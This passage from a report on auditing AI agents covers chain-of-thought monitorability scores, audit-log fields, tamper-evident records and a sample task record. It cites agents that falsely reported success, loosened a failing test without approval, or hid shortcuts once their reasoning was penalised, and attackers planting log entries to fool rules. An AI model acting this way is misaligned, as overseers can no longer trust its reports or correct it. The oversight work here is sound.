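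A second family of measures, from Guan and colleagues, tests whether a monitor can learn something specific from the model's reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three kinds of test. The monitor can't see the model's final answer in any of them. In a process test, the monitor tries to identify steps the model took, such as the theorems it used in a proof. In an outcome test, it tries to predict a property of the answer. In an intervention test, the researchers change the question, perhaps by adding a hint, and the monitor tries to tell whether the change influenced the model.

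*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) scores such tests with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity,

where specificity is the share of cases without the property that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but scores zero, which is why the measure multiplies the two.

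Intervention tests are harder to score because a hint may have no effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes taking 30 responses to each question with the intervention and 30 without, and keeping only questions where the difference between the two sets was too large to be likely by chance. Even then, nobody knows which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 80 of 100 with it. If the hint never steered the model away from that answer, it caused 60 of the 80. But it might also have steered the model away in the 20 runs where the model would otherwise have given that answer, in which case it caused all 80.

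*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores a monitor by comparing the number of answers it flags with the minimum number the hint must have caused. If the monitor flags 48 of the 80 answers (60%) and the minimum is 60 (75%), the score is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. But if the hint caused all 80, the monitor found only 60% of the cases. *Learning to Be Monitored* objects to relying on observed outcomes alone for this reason, and calculates its measure with both a lower and an upper bound. An overseer who compares two models on such a score should check that both figures use the same bound.

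### The case against reading more

One person would need months to read the maintenance agent's 1,000 traces. Using a model is much cheaper, but if a monitor rereads the whole conversation at every step, its cost grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

Narratives can also be false or overstated, like many of the coding agents' reports described earlier. An agent can also mislead without technically lying, as the one that "aligned the tests" did. A fluent explanation may be more dangerous than none if it leads a reviewer to skip the log.

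The model's private reasoning has a different weakness, because it may not match the computation that produced the action. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it does match, but Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this directly without a way to interpret the model's internal workings. They instead ask only whether the reasoning lets a monitor detect misbehaviour. That is enough for many purposes, but misbehaviour may still have occurred even if the monitor finds none.

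This weakness is growing. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. The model can also do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still legible.

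These are good reasons not to depend on the model's reasoning, and to improve the action log, which doesn't rely on the model to report its reasoning accurately. They only weakly support discarding the reasoning, since the text takes little storage and an investigator who has it can decide how much to trust it.

### What current logs leave out

Action logs often lack the fields needed to tell whether an action was allowed. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from three public test collections and checked them against rules such as "a destructive action needs an earlier approval". They found explicit approvals in none of the 6,899 runs in AgentDojo, 6 of the 483 in STAC and 2 of the 571 in R-Judge. None of the collections had real timestamps.

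Without approvals, the rules could only flag every risky action. On AgentDojo they flagged 70% of successful attacks, but also 29% of harmless runs, because harmless tasks also involve sending emails and moving money. In the banking tasks, it helped to add whether the payee appeared in earlier account records. A rule against any transfer flagged 44% of harmless runs, while a rule against transfers to payees not in those records flagged 24%. Detection of attacks fell only from 79% to 70%.

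Timestamps matter when permission expires. If a customer's consent lasts 24 hours, exporting the data after 12 hours is allowed and exporting it after 48 is not. A log that keeps only the order of events looks the same in both cases.

These are test logs, and a deployed system may record more. The gap exists in AgentDojo because the user speaks only once, at the start, so no one can approve a proposed action later. A fourth collection, τ-bench, requires the agent to ask before it changes anything, and in 52.5% of its 1,980 runs the user gives permission before the change. An approval field in the log is useful only if the work includes a step at which someone can approve.

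A log can also contain evidence that an attacker put there. When the researchers planted a line that made the attacker's account look like a known contact, the improved rule cleared 94% of the banking transfers it had flagged. The same trick worked on 99% of the emails that a similar rule had flagged. Accepting a contact only if it came back in answer to a lookup the agent had actually made stopped the trick, with no loss of detection. The log therefore has to record where each value came from. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event:

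- the time, the session and who acted
- the tool, the action, the object it affected and any recipient
- the source of the information and how far the system trusts that source
- the approval, if there was one
- the state of the system before and after

In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) simulated 240 agent runs, half of them with a deliberate fault, such as a planted instruction or an approval used twice. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults, while their full record revealed 98.3% with no false alarms. They designed the record and chose the faults, so the 98.3% doesn't show how well the record would reveal unexpected problems, but the comparison does show how much a log of tool calls can miss.

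When a conversation gets too long, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary, which may leave out one of the user's instructions. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. If the agent then violates the missing instruction, its tool calls may look like disobedience. A record of what each summary left out would show overseers that the agent no longer had the instruction.

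Storage is a minor obstacle. Their records averaged 524 bytes, so a task with a thousand of them needs about half a megabyte, plus space for the full text they point to. Screenshots need far more. Privacy is a more serious problem, because a complete log may contain customers' data and needs its own access rules and deletion date.

### What an auditable record has to contain

Nian and colleagues propose a framework that turns the five questions an auditor must answer into measurements. The last column of this table applies them to the maintenance agent.

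| Question | What to measure | What the maintenance agent's log needs |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log, and share of the necessary fields in each | Every edit, with the text before and after |
| In what context? | Share of the work's phases in the log | Blocked attempts, retries and requests for approval |
| Did it comply? | Share of the rules that the log can decide | Who approved which edit, and when |
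| Who was responsible? | Share of actions traceable through every person and program involved | The person who set the task, the model version and any other agent that helped |
| Is the evidence sound? | Protection on a scale from 0 to 3 | Signed entries that the agent can't alter |

At level 0 of the last scale, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing one breaks the chain. At level 3, a digital signature lets an outsider verify the log without relying on the company's system.

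The company sets a minimum for each measurement, and the system counts as auditable for a given set of rules only if it meets every minimum, so a perfect score for protection can't compensate for a missing approval field. Nian and colleagues also admit that their measure of phases has a gap. If a log contains no approval, it may be that nobody gave approval or that nobody recorded it. Telling these apart may require marking the start and end of each phase. For the maintenance agent, the software could write "no approval requested" before every edit made without an approval request.

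### A combined record for one task

Suppose the agent repeats the date-library task under a better system. The list now includes "completed with deviation", and the agent must also answer a few yes-or-no questions.

| Part of the record | Content for this task | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Code and flags | "Completed with deviation", list version 2; edited a test: yes; changed files outside the task: no | Counted for every task |
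| Pointer to evidence | Log entries 31 to 36, and the fingerprint of the finished code | Checked by a program for every task |
| Short free text | "One date test failed after the update. I loosened it to allow a day's difference. I did not find the cause." | Read for every deviation and for a random sample of the rest |
| Log: actions | 14:02, test failed. 14:05, agent edited the test, no approval requested. 14:06, test passed. | Read for the same tasks as the free text |
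| Log: reasoning | The agent's full written reasoning, unedited | Opened by a person only on suspicion, and never used as a training reward |

The agent writes the free text before it picks the code. A three-sentence limit keeps reading time down and leaves little room for persuasion. The software creates the pointer, because an agent that chose its own evidence could point to the passing test and leave out the edit.

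The random sample has to include tasks coded "success", because the 60 hidden problems were in those tasks. About 150 of these tasks would probably contain at least one example of each kind of problem. The reviewer reads the action log and decides on a code before looking at the code the agent chose and its explanation. The agent's reasoning is worth reading if the two codes differ or if an automated check finds a mismatch, such as a flag indicating that no test was edited when the log contains an edit, or a "success" whose finished code fails the original tests.

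A company can also have a model read the reasoning for every task and alert a person when it finds something. The alert may start an investigation, but neither the alert nor the reasoning should affect the agent's reward. Otherwise, the agent may take more of its shortcuts without mentioning them, as Gemini did after Google's accidental penalty. To reward good work, the developer can use the original tests, which the agent can't edit.

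Some vendors don't supply the agent's reasoning, or supply only a summary written by another model. In either case, the record should include a note that the reasoning is missing or summarized, so that an investigator doesn't mistake a summary for what the agent wrote.
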